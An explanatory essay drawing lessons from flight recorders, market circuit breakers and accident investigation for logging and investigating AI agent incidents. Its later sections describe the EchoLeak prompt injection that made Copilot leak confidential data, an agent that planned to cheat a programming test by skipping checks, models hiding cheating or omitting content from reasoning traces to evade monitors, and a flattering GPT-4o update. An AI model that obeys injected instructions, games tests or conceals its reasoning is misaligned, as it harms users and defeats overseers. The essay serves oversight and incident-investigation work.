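# Flight recorders, circuit breakers and incident review: lessons from safety-critical industries for governing AI agents

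## How recorders, trading halts and accident investigation came about

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. While a chatbot answers questions, an agent can book a flight, edit a program or pay an invoice, working out each step as it goes. Agents sometimes do damage. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made changes the user had not intended, until the computer no longer worked. They call this an incident, which they define as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm.

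Agents are hard to supervise even when they work well most of the time. An agent can take dozens of actions while its user is still reading about the first. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and any flaw in the model is present in every copy. It is also difficult to find out afterwards why an agent did something. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can read the code to find the logical error. Blay Whitby, an AI ethicist writing for BCS, the British professional body for IT, points out that this no longer works for AI systems, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions somebody wrote. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but this reasoning trace may not reflect everything that drives their behaviour.

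Anyone who deploys agents therefore has to decide what to record of their activity, when to stop them automatically and who should investigate failures. Aviation and finance had to answer these questions decades ago. Airliners carry flight recorders, crash-protected devices that store flight data and cockpit sound. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall past a preset limit. Many countries employ accident investigators whose only job is to prevent future crashes, and who leave blame to the courts. These measures all seem like common sense now, but many of them did not to the people first subject to them.

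### Flight recorders

The De Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and it flew higher and faster than any passenger aircraft before it. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm over India. In January 1954 another exploded at 25,000 feet over the Mediterranean. The Comets stopped flying while engineers guessed at the cause and made more than sixty modifications, including new fuel pipes and smoke detectors. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a third aircraft came down near Stromboli, with no survivors and no witnesses. British inquiries eventually traced the accidents to metal fatigue, which the modifications had not addressed. Repeated pressurisation had weakened the fuselage at places such as the corners of the cabin windows.

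David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, attended one of the meetings where experts tried to explain the early crashes. Fifty or sixty people each offered a theory, but nobody could prove any of them from the scattered wreckage. Someone suggested a hijacking, and someone else asked how they would ever know. Warren had recently seen a pocket-sized wire recorder at a trade exhibition and had imagined taping jazz concerts with it. He realized that if one had been running in the cockpit and somebody had found the wire, the experts could have listened to it. *The ARL ‘Black Box’ Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001), a history thesis based on archives and interviews, gives the fullest account, but the minutes of the meeting no longer exist and the story rests on Warren's own memory.

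Warren's superintendent told him to leave the idea to the instruments group and get back to blowing up fuel tanks. A more sympathetic successor had him write it up as a short technical memorandum, which he produced in April 1954. A closed loop of steel wire would run past an erasing head and then a recording head in a cycle of about two minutes, so that it always held the last two minutes of cockpit conversation. An accident would switch the machine off and preserve the recording. Warren reasoned that most accidents give the pilot some warning, which he would probably mention aloud, though Warren did not expect the crew to announce the cause of a crash. He also reasoned that a recording that broke off in the middle of ordinary talk would suggest something sudden, like an exploding tank.

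The laboratory sent the memorandum to manufacturers, ministries and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, and later to airlines and regulators. Nobody replied. At the end of 1955 a Commonwealth research council discussed the proposal and agreed to take no action because of the practical difficulties. Warren kept working on the recorder in his spare time, added instrument readings to the voice channel, and by the end of 1957 had a working prototype that could store four hours of speech and readings. In 1958 the Australian Department of Civil Aviation said that the device had "little immediate use in civil aircraft". The air force thought it "would yield more expletives than explanations".

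Sear's evidence helps explain this resistance, which Schofield (2014), who worked with Warren for a time, finds the most curious part of the history because the recorder only gathered reliable data. In the letter that journalists have quoted against it ever since, the civil aviation department also said that the recorder had value for test flying and offered trials, though no money. Peter Langford, who signed the letter, later explained that the department's job was safety, and that carrying a recorder did not make an aircraft less likely to crash. He added that the department could not make a device compulsory before anyone was manufacturing it, having once done so with other equipment that then failed, at great expense to the airlines. Manufacturers saw no market without a legal requirement. The British firm EMI took the project on but dropped it in 1959 when its accountants compared the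 costs with the likely profit. Australia had also had very few accidents, and decades later Warren himself declined to blame the officials for not worrying about something that had not happened in ten years.

On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship of Trans Australian Airlines crashed into the sea off Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. A public inquiry sat for thirteen days but could not determine the cause. The pilot might have relied too much on what he could see, the instruments might have failed, or there might have been a sudden emergency. Accounts differ on what the judge did. The Australian government's Defence Science and Technology Group, in *Black box flight recorder*, credits him with ordering recorders for all future Australian aircraft. Sear found that the judge only recommended further research, which the minister accepted and turned into a requirement. In March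 1961 the government announced that airliners would have to carry recorders, including cockpit voice recorders, by January 1963.

This was the first requirement for voice recording anywhere. American regulators had earlier required recorders for flight data only, first on aircraft operating above 25,000 feet and then, from August 1960, on all turbine-powered airliners. The Australian deadline was not met. The airlines ordered an American recorder that used magnetic tape, which is harder to protect from fire than steel wire, and its development ran late. Fraser and Warren, in *The Black Box*, recall that voice recorders were still not in service when the next Australian airliner crashed, at Winton in Queensland, and that the difficulties ended only in 1967, thirteen years after the memorandum.

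Unlike other critics, pilots objected to being monitored. In 1960 their union told newspapers that it would object to "a spy flying alongside the pilot". It argued that no other workforce had to work under continuous electronic eavesdropping, and that pilots had no say in what their employers or the courts might do with the tapes. Warren had anticipated this objection in 1954 and proposed a short recording loop, so that after an uneventful flight the crew's conversation would be gone by the time the aircraft had taxied in. The 1961 requirement accordingly included a device to erase the cockpit recording once a flight had ended safely.

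Pilots still worried about who would get hold of the tapes that survived. In 1983 police in Victoria seized a cockpit recording after a hijacking, hoping to identify the hijacker by his voice. The pilots' union authorised its president to have every pilot in Australia switch off the recorders if anyone managed to read the tape. The police failed to decode it, and a year later parliament made such recordings inadmissible in criminal proceedings against crew members and barred employers from using them for discipline. Pilots got this legal protection partly because they could make the recorders useless.

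### Market-wide trading halts

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the best-known index of American share prices, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8 percent. President Reagan appointed a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to find out what had happened, and gave it sixty days. Its report, usually called the Brady report, appeared in January 1988.

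The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) attributed the start of the 1987 crash to ordinary bad news, a large trade deficit and a tax proposal that hurt takeover stocks, but it was interested in how fast prices fell. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits a fund's losses by selling more as prices fall, whatever the price. They sold shares and stock-index futures, which are in effect bets on the price of a group of shares. Other traders expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it, which pushed prices down and set off another round. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. From the previous Tuesday to that Monday evening, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of them changed hands.

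Nobody was in a position to halt trading. David Ruder, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, had suggested brief trading halts two weeks earlier. On the day of the crash he told reporters that the SEC could not order one without an unprecedented presidential order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Yet to Issue Recommendation*. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged, and by midday on 20 October trading had still stopped in many individual shares. Several options and futures exchanges had also suspended trading without coordinating with one another. Amid rumours that some clearinghouses, the institutions that settle trades, might fail, the Federal Reserve stepped in to supply money and restore confidence.

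The Brady report based its case for circuit breakers on this disorder. The task force conceded that halts can trap investors in a falling market and interfere with strategies meant to reduce risk. But it argued that a violent enough fall will stop trading anyway, and that the markets would do better to design halts in advance than to be stopped by "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned pause would give everyone time to settle up and check who was still solvent. It would also let exchanges publish how far sell orders outnumbered buy orders, which might bring in buyers.

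The task force also argued that trading halts would change how investors behaved before a crisis. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could always sell huge amounts quickly, but they could not all do so at once. The task force called this an illusion of liquidity. If the rules provided for halts from the start, investors would find it harder to deceive themselves, and fewer would adopt strategies that could work only if nobody else used them.

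It also said that halts had to cover shares, options and futures together. When the New York order system jammed, traders could no longer profit from buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares, so the futures market lost much-needed buyers. Futures prices sank below share prices, which dragged shares down further.

The exchanges were not eager to adopt circuit breakers. John Phelan, chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, accepted most of the panel's analysis of the crash but did not endorse additional circuit breakers because he thought the markets already had provisions for temporary halts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. His exchange tried a narrower measure, closing its automated order system to one kind of computer-driven trading on days when the Dow had moved by 50 points. SEC staff examined two such days in April 1988 and found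 the restriction largely ineffective because brokers had carried the same orders to the trading floor by hand, which the rule allowed.

In May a working group of the Treasury and the financial regulators proposed specific terms for Brady's idea. Trading in all these markets would halt for one hour once the Dow had fallen 250 points in a day, and for two more hours at 400 points, which were then falls of roughly 12 and 20 percent. The group did not adopt the task force's proposal for a single agency to oversee the linked markets, and could not agree on tougher rules for trading futures with borrowed money. The Dow had fallen by more than 250 points on only one day in its history, and Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, said he hoped never to see the halt used. Robert Kirby, a member of Brady's task force, thought the plan was far too timid. "At 250 points, they must be out the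 window ledge by then," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. He preferred something like a fifteen-minute pause after a 100-point fall, so that halts became routine.

The exchanges' new rules used the higher numbers. Ruder told the Senate in a letter, SEC (1988), that the commission had approved the rules, and they took effect as a one-year trial on 20 October 1988, a year and a day after the crash. Some in the industry still expected a halt to frighten investors into selling. *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that they pointed to Hong Kong, where the market had closed during the crash and prices plunged when it reopened. Neither side had evidence from a market-wide halt under the rules until the first one, on 27 October 1997. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998),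 which recorded that halt, thought the day's fall had not called for one.

### Accident investigation

Official investigation of air crashes is older than both flight recorders and market circuit breakers. In the United States it dates from the Air Commerce Act of 1926, in which Congress charged the Department of Commerce with finding the causes of aircraft accidents. On 11 April 1951 the Council of ICAO adopted the first common international standards for accident inquiries as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on which international civil aviation is based. The first edition was titled *Aircraft Accident Inquiry*, and the thirteenth, in force since November 2024, is titled *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

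Practices still differed between countries under the standards. The treaty asks a state to notify ICAO where its own rules differ, and by June 1952 there were enough differences for ICAO to publish them separately in its *Supplement to Annex 13* (1952). In Whitby's account, it did become established practice for investigators to look for causes rather than culprits, and to publish their findings so that an airline on one continent can learn from a crash on another.

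In the United States, the argument was about who should employ the investigators. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated the airlines, took over accident investigation in 1940. When it created the Department of Transportation, Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within the department to investigate accidents in aviation and other forms of transport. The NTSB began work on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff from the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

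The arrangement had an obvious weakness because the board's inquiries often led back to the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the safety rules for American aviation and belonged to the same department. In 1974 Congress took the NTSB out of the department, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of every other. The separation took effect on 1 April 1975. The NTSB explains in its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* that an accident may expose failings in the transport system, which the department has a large part in running and regulating.

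### A common pattern, and its limits

Recorders and trading halts came about in much the same way. A disaster showed that something was missing, somebody proposed a remedy, the people it would affect objected, and a government or regulator eventually made it binding. Trading halts came much faster, with the first rules nine months after the Brady report, while voice recorders took thirteen years to get from Warren's memorandum to regular use in his own country. Brady had a presidential commission and a disaster that investors across America had felt, while Warren was a chemist working outside his field, writing about foreign crashes in a country that had hardly any. Warren's remedy also had to be invented, manufactured and fireproofed, whereas the exchanges mostly had to change their rules.

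Accident investigation fits the pattern less well. It developed through a series of statutes over half a century, and Congress gave a conflict of interest as its reason for the last one. No particular crash appears in the NTSB's own account of that step.

The objectors changed the designs. Pilots won automatic erasure of cockpit tapes and, later, limits on how courts and employers could use them. Market trading halts were given thresholds so high that nine years passed before one was triggered. The objections had some basis. Police did seek a cockpit tape, and some economists still make a serious case that investors will rush to sell ahead of a halt.

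Langford is also right that a recorder does not prevent a crash, but it can make later flights safer, though only if somebody competent reads the record and somebody else acts on the findings. A trading halt, by contrast, takes effect during the emergency, before anyone has understood the cause, and does not by itself reveal the cause. An organisation that adopts one of these practices without the others should expect only part of the benefit.

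### First proposals for AI

Researchers began to carry these ideas over to AI in the 2010s, starting with the recorder. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder. In 2020 Gregory Falco and Joshua Siegel published a design for a tamper-resistant audit trail in connected and automated cars. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, drew on both papers for a general design, the *RAI* ("responsible AI") *Black Box*. It continuously stores what a system senses, its internal state, its decisions, and what it and its operator do, with the time and place. These early designs were intended mainly for machines that move about in the physical world, where accidents are easy to recognize.

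Whitby wants no-blame investigations of software and AI failures, with published findings, as well as recorders. He answers the objection that the technology is a trade secret by pointing out that aircraft manufacturers and airlines also compete, yet accept that an investigator may examine their products and practices in detail and in public. He also argues that investigators can cope with being unable to see inside a neural network, because air accident investigators have always faced the same problem with the pilot's brain. They ask what information the pilot had, what training he had received for that situation, and how he responded.

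Ezell and colleagues ask for very similar information about AI agents: activity logs (time-stamped records of an agent's inputs and actions), documentation of how its developer built and trained it, and details of the tools it used. Very little of this is public at present. Existing AI incident databases are voluntary and rely largely on public information, so they usually lack an agent's reasoning trace and other sensitive material that might explain what went wrong.

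## Choosing what to record

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep much more information about their agents than anyone publishes now. Keeping everything is rarely practical, so someone has to choose what to record. Aviation has been making this choice since the 1950s, often after a crash in which the recorder had missed what investigators most needed to know.

### Aircraft data

The first flight data recorders stored five quantities: acceleration, airspeed, compass heading, altitude and time. They marked these on a roll of steel foil that moved at about four inches an hour (Sparks, 2000, *NTSB Seeks the Black Boxes*). An investigator could work out from the foil roughly where the aircraft had gone and how violently it had moved, but not what the pilots had been doing with the controls.

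Regulators wanted more data by the 1970s, and the recorders of the time could not process it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, the solution was a separate unit that collects readings from sensors around the aircraft. But the rules changed slowly. In 1987 some American airliners still had foil recorders with six parameters, one of which was when the crew used the radio. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave operators of these aircraft two years to switch to digital recorders and seven years to reach eleven parameters. The Federal Register's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* lists the five additions: pitch, roll, forward acceleration, the thrust of each engine, and the position of either the control column or the surface it moves. The FAA required six, eleven or seventeen parameters, depending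 on an aircraft's age.

An aircraft's control surfaces normally move with the pilot's controls, so recording one or the other is usually enough. Two Boeing 737 crashes, near Colorado Springs in March 1991 and near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in September 1994, were exceptions. In both, the rudder appears to have swung hard to one side without a command from the pilots, and the aircraft rolled and dived. A pilot who pushed a rudder pedal to the floor could have caused the same movement, so investigators needed the positions of both the pedals and the rudder to tell the two causes apart. Neither aircraft's recorder stored either position.

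In February 1995 the NTSB asked for recorders that captured both how the pilots moved the controls and how the control surfaces responded. It wanted them on every 737 by the end of that year. According to the FAA, the board acknowledged the large cost but thought public safety outweighed it. The FAA issued a rule in 1997 that applied to airliners generally and gave operators of older aircraft until August 2001 to comply.

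That rule, with later amendments, is still in force. The text in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the US government's online edition of its regulations, has a numbered list of 91 parameters. How many of them an airliner must record depends on when it left the factory:

| Date of manufacture | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| Up to 11 October 1991 | generally 18 or 22, depending on the equipment already on board |
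| After 11 October 1991 | 34 |
| After 18 August 2000 | 57 |
| After 19 August 2002 | 88 |

Many of the entries come in pairs, such as brake pedal position and brake pressure, throttle lever position and engine thrust, or the altitude selected on the autopilot and the aircraft's actual altitude. Each pair lets an investigator separate what somebody asked the aircraft to do from what it did. Number 88 is the force that the pilots applied to the controls, which helps show whether a pilot's foot moved a pedal. The last three parameters apply only to 737s and concern the yaw damper, a device that makes small rudder movements automatically, and a valve in the standby rudder system. The FAA added them in 2008, on the NTSB's advice, after the two crashes and several lesser incidents.

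The rule also sets a range, an accuracy and a sampling interval for each parameter, and it requires operators to keep the documents needed to convert the stored values back into feet, knots or degrees. To hold down costs, the FAA requires many of the parameters only if the aircraft already has a source for the information.

### Cockpit sound

The main argument about cockpit voice recorders has been over how many minutes or hours of sound they should keep. American recorders, which date from 1966, originally kept the last 30 minutes. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) lengthened some of these recordings, and two hours became the standard. In February 2026 the FAA raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft.

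A two-hour loop works well for a crash because the crash stops the recorder. After a near miss, the aircraft usually flies on, and the recorder keeps overwriting its oldest audio unless somebody switches it off. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco lined up instead with the parallel taxiway, where other aircraft were waiting. It descended to 100 feet above the ground and passed over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the approach. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen, said or decided.

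FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which investigators found the cockpit voice recording overwritten, and at least 14 more since then. International standards had already called for 25 hours of recording on large new airliners built from 2021. The extra capacity costs between almost nothing and about $5,200 per aircraft, so the remaining objection to long recordings is privacy.

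### Car recorders

Cars also have recorders, but these cover a much shorter period. The American rule, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require manufacturers to fit an event data recorder, but any they do fit must store certain crash data. These include the car's speed, throttle and brake use, whether the driver wore a seat belt, when the airbags fired and how sharply the car slowed. The original rule required five seconds of data from before the crash, at two readings a second, and a fraction of a second from the impact itself.

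This is enough to find out how hard the car hit something and whether the airbags and belts worked. It is less useful for explaining why the car crashed, because a driver may make the decisive mistake, or start to correct it, more than five seconds earlier. Congress ordered a study of how many seconds of data investigators needed, and in December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule requiring future cars to record 20 seconds, at ten readings a second.

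When a car can steer itself and hand control back to a person, investigators and courts also want to know which of them was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, therefore requires a separate recorder. It makes an entry when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or serious fault, but it doesn't continuously record speed or position. Each entry has the date and time and, where relevant, a reason, such as whether the driver turned off the system by pressing a button or by turning the wheel. The recorder must have room for 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of driving.

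These devices differ so much because their designers wanted to answer different questions. Someone judging an airbag needs a few hundred milliseconds of data in fine detail, while someone deciding who was driving needs very little detail but may need it months later. A good test for any field in a log is therefore whether an investigator will need it to answer a particular question, and the same test helps to settle how often to record it and how long to keep it. The test is imperfect because nobody can list all the questions in advance. The 737 investigators needed rudder data that no rule had required. New aircraft parameters can mean new sensors and wiring, so regulators had reason to wait for proof that a parameter was needed. An agent's inputs and outputs already exist as text or images on a computer, so its developer can record more freely.

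### What investigators need to know about an agent

Ezell and colleagues build their list for AI agents in the same way, starting from the possible causes of an incident and asking what evidence would reveal each one. They divide the causes into three types. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task and surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out its choice. They use this last term only to classify behaviour, without claiming that agents think as people do.

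Activity logs provide the most evidence. User prompts and outside material such as web pages help identify contextual causes, and logs from each part of the scaffolding help identify system causes. The agent's actions and reasoning trace help identify all three kinds of cause. The paper recommends separate logs for every component, because an agent may contain several models and filters, and a record of only the final output would not show which of them failed.

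System documentation matters because some faults do not show up in any single run. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company found the cause hard to identify, and concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have done harm in combination. An investigator could read thousands of conversations without discovering this. A log of what the developer changed in each version, in the training data or the scaffolding, at least gives the investigator a list of possible causes.

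Information about tools helps show what happened outside the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest recording which version of a tool the agent used, what the tool allowed it to do, how it got access, what errors came back, and the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Some of this information is missing from the activity log. For example, an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. The outside service may have its own records, and aviation has long used such sources. Grossi (2006), in *Aviation Recorder Overview*, lists air traffic control radar and radio recordings among the main evidence available to accident investigators, along with data in the memories of individual aircraft systems.

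Investigators may also need records of the organisation around the agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends preserving records of design changes made after release, risks that managers knowingly accepted, and who had to approve what. An activity log might show that an agent had permission to spend $50,000, but an investigator would also want to know who gave that permission and why.

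Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. In 2025, security researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. Public information is enough to show that the attacker's text reached Copilot through the inbox, which is a contextual factor. It also shows that the scaffolding failed to catch either the malicious instructions coming in or the confidential data going out, which is a system factor.

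Copilot may have obeyed the hidden instructions because it failed to tell them from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as suspicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case, but in the second the model would need different training. To find out which happened, according to the paper, investigators would need the email and intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace, and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch. They could then also judge whether the patch had dealt with the cause.

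### Replaying a run

An investigator can test an explanation by running the agent again. If the agent obeyed a malicious email, she could remove one sentence from the email and see whether it still obeys. She needs the exact version of the model, because the developer may have updated it since the incident. She also needs the full context, meaning all the input the model received at that step, and the settings. These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the random seed, a number that determines the outcome of those random choices. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep all of this and, for serious incidents, give investigators secure access to the model and its scaffolding.

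The state of the tools is harder to preserve. By the time anyone investigates, a shop may have changed its prices and a colleague may have answered the agent's email. A live rerun could also repeat the damage, for instance by placing a second order. The usual solution is to give the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the tools. This works only while the agent makes the same calls as before, because the recording has no results for a new call, such as a different search.

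When rerun, the agent may well search for something else. Even with the randomness set to zero, model servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the rounding in their arithmetic enough to change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. A different word early on can lead to a different plan. If each step had just a 1 percent chance of coming out differently, a 200-step run would have about a 13 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of repeating exactly. An investigator should therefore rerun an important step many times and count the outcomes. If the agent obeys the email in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 2 of 100 when the suspect sentence is removed, that is good evidence about the cause, even though no run matches the original.

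Reconstructing a model's internal activity is easier than making the model behave the same way twice. An investigator can run the saved text, including the agent's own output, back through the same model without generating new text, and the internal activity at each word will be very nearly what it was the first time. Researchers still have trouble interpreting this activity, but a developer that keeps the full text and the old model may be able to examine it later with better methods.

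### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace can save an investigator much of this work. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its trace to cheat on a programming test by skipping the checks, and then did so. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the ability to do so might be fragile and that developers' own decisions could destroy it. Experiments had already shown that a model penalised for writing about cheating can learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

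Recent tests show that models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published its findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, "some faster than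 we anticipated".

The exact figure is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, estimates that the length of task Astra can do half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade, so even 15 minutes is well ahead of their forecast.

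What models do write also appears to be becoming less informative. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, says that Astra's shorter traces "often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text in general, which is the aim of training larger ones, they also get better at reasoning without writing.

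When a model reasons silently, the log still contains what the agent read, what it did and what came back. It does not show which inputs affected the agent's actions, which alternatives the agent considered or whether it noticed anything wrong. An investigator of EchoLeak could establish that Copilot had received the email and sent the data. But without an informative trace, she could not tell whether Copilot had failed to notice the attack or had decided to go along with it, except by experimenting with the model. An empty trace does not show that the model gave the matter no thought. Developers should keep reasoning traces, but label them as the model's own account and plan for investigations in which the traces don't help. For those investigations, they need to keep the full inputs and old versions of the model.

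### A purchasing agent's log

Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 40 office chairs for less than $12,000 from its list of approved suppliers. The agent takes 200 steps to search, compare, request quotes and order. The chairs arrive from a supplier that is not on the list. A log that could explain this might contain the following:

| What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The request, the system prompt and the supplier list, with their versions | What had people told the agent to do? |
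| Every page, message and tool result, in full | What information did it have? |
| Each tool call, with the exact values entered | What did it try to do? |
| The basket before and after, the order confirmation and any errors | What happened in the shop's system? |
| The account, its spending limit, and who approved the order on what information | Who allowed it? |
| The reasoning trace | What reasons did the model write down? |
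| The versions and settings of the model and scaffolding | Can anyone reconstruct the run? |
| The run number, step number and time | In what order did things happen? |

If the supplier list was out of date, the versions in the first row will show it. If the agent ordered from an approved supplier and the shop's website substituted another seller, the tool call won't match the order confirmation, much as a rudder's position might not match the pedal's. Or a manager may have approved the purchase on a screen that showed only the total price. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and a log that read "order placed, $11,400" would not support any of them.

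How much space the record takes depends on how the company saves it. Language models process text in tokens, which average about four characters, or four bytes, in English. Say the agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each of its 200 steps adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results. The context then grows from 12,000 tokens after the first step to 410,000 after the last. If the company saves the full context at every step, it stores the instructions and the first step's content 200 times, the second step's content 199 times, and so on, for a total of 42.2 million tokens, or about 169 megabytes. If it saves the instructions once and then only each step's new content, it stores 410,000 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes, roughly a hundredth as much.

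The gap widens with longer runs, because new content grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the repeated contexts grow roughly with the square of that number. At 10,000 runs a day, six months of full contexts would fill about 309 terabytes, against 3 terabytes for new content only. Compression would shrink the larger figure considerably, since most of the data is repeated. Images could also change the comparison, because if the agent used a browser and saved a half-megabyte screenshot at every step, the screenshots would take up 100 megabytes per run however the company stored the text.

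Saving only new content can mislead an investigator, because many agents shorten their context when it gets too long, by deleting old material or replacing it with a summary. An investigator who joined the saved pieces together would overestimate how much the model had in its context. She might conclude that the agent ignored the supplier list at step 140 when the scaffolding had dropped the list at step 120. The log should therefore include every deletion and summary, with an occasional copy of the full context as a check. A copy every 50 steps would raise the total for one run to 5.8 megabytes, which seems a reasonable amount of storage for a record of what the agent could see.

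### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping its provider (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

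The article does not list fields as the aviation rule does, with one exception. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits must log at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter. This flexibility is understandable in a law that covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, but a provider could record far less than Ezell and colleagues recommend and still argue that it had complied.

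Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Some companies usually keep records for much less time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and up to two years where it had found a breach of its rules, while both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period that developers extend if an investigation begins, with longer storage from the outset for agents that spend money or work in other risky settings.

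The words "under their control" matter for agents because the record may be split between deployer and developer. A deployer that rents an agent over the internet may hold only a list of its actions, while the developer holds the reasoning traces and scaffolding logs. Many agents also fall outside these articles. The chair-buying agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case the articles would not require the company or the developer to log anything the agent did.

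## Keeping the record intact and controlling who reads it

A company that logs everything its agent does can still find the log missing or altered when it needs it. A routine clean-up may delete the log, or the agent may change it, since many agents have permission to edit files. A full log also contains a lot of private information about the people the agent dealt with, so somebody has to decide who may read it. Aviation has worked on both problems for decades and has had the most success in making recorders physically tough.

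### Surviving a crash

Manufacturers build modern recorders to ED-112A, a specification that EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, published in 2013. The memory sits inside an armoured, insulated capsule designed to survive a crash that destroys the rest of the recorder. Engineers test the capsule with a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity. They drop a 227-kilogram weight with a steel pin onto it from three metres, and squeeze it for five minutes with about the weight of a large car. They also heat it in a 1,100°C fire for an hour to simulate burning fuel. Another test lasts ten hours at 260°C, because a smouldering fire can slowly heat the memory through insulation that would withstand a short, hot one. The memory must also survive a month in seawater and the pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres.

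Each recorder carries a beacon that emits ultrasonic pulses when it gets wet, so that searchers can find the recorder underwater. When an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, the beacons had enough battery for about 30 days, and searchers did not find the wreck in that time. They recovered the recorders almost two years later from a depth of about 3,900 metres, and investigators could still read them. Newer beacons must last 90 days.

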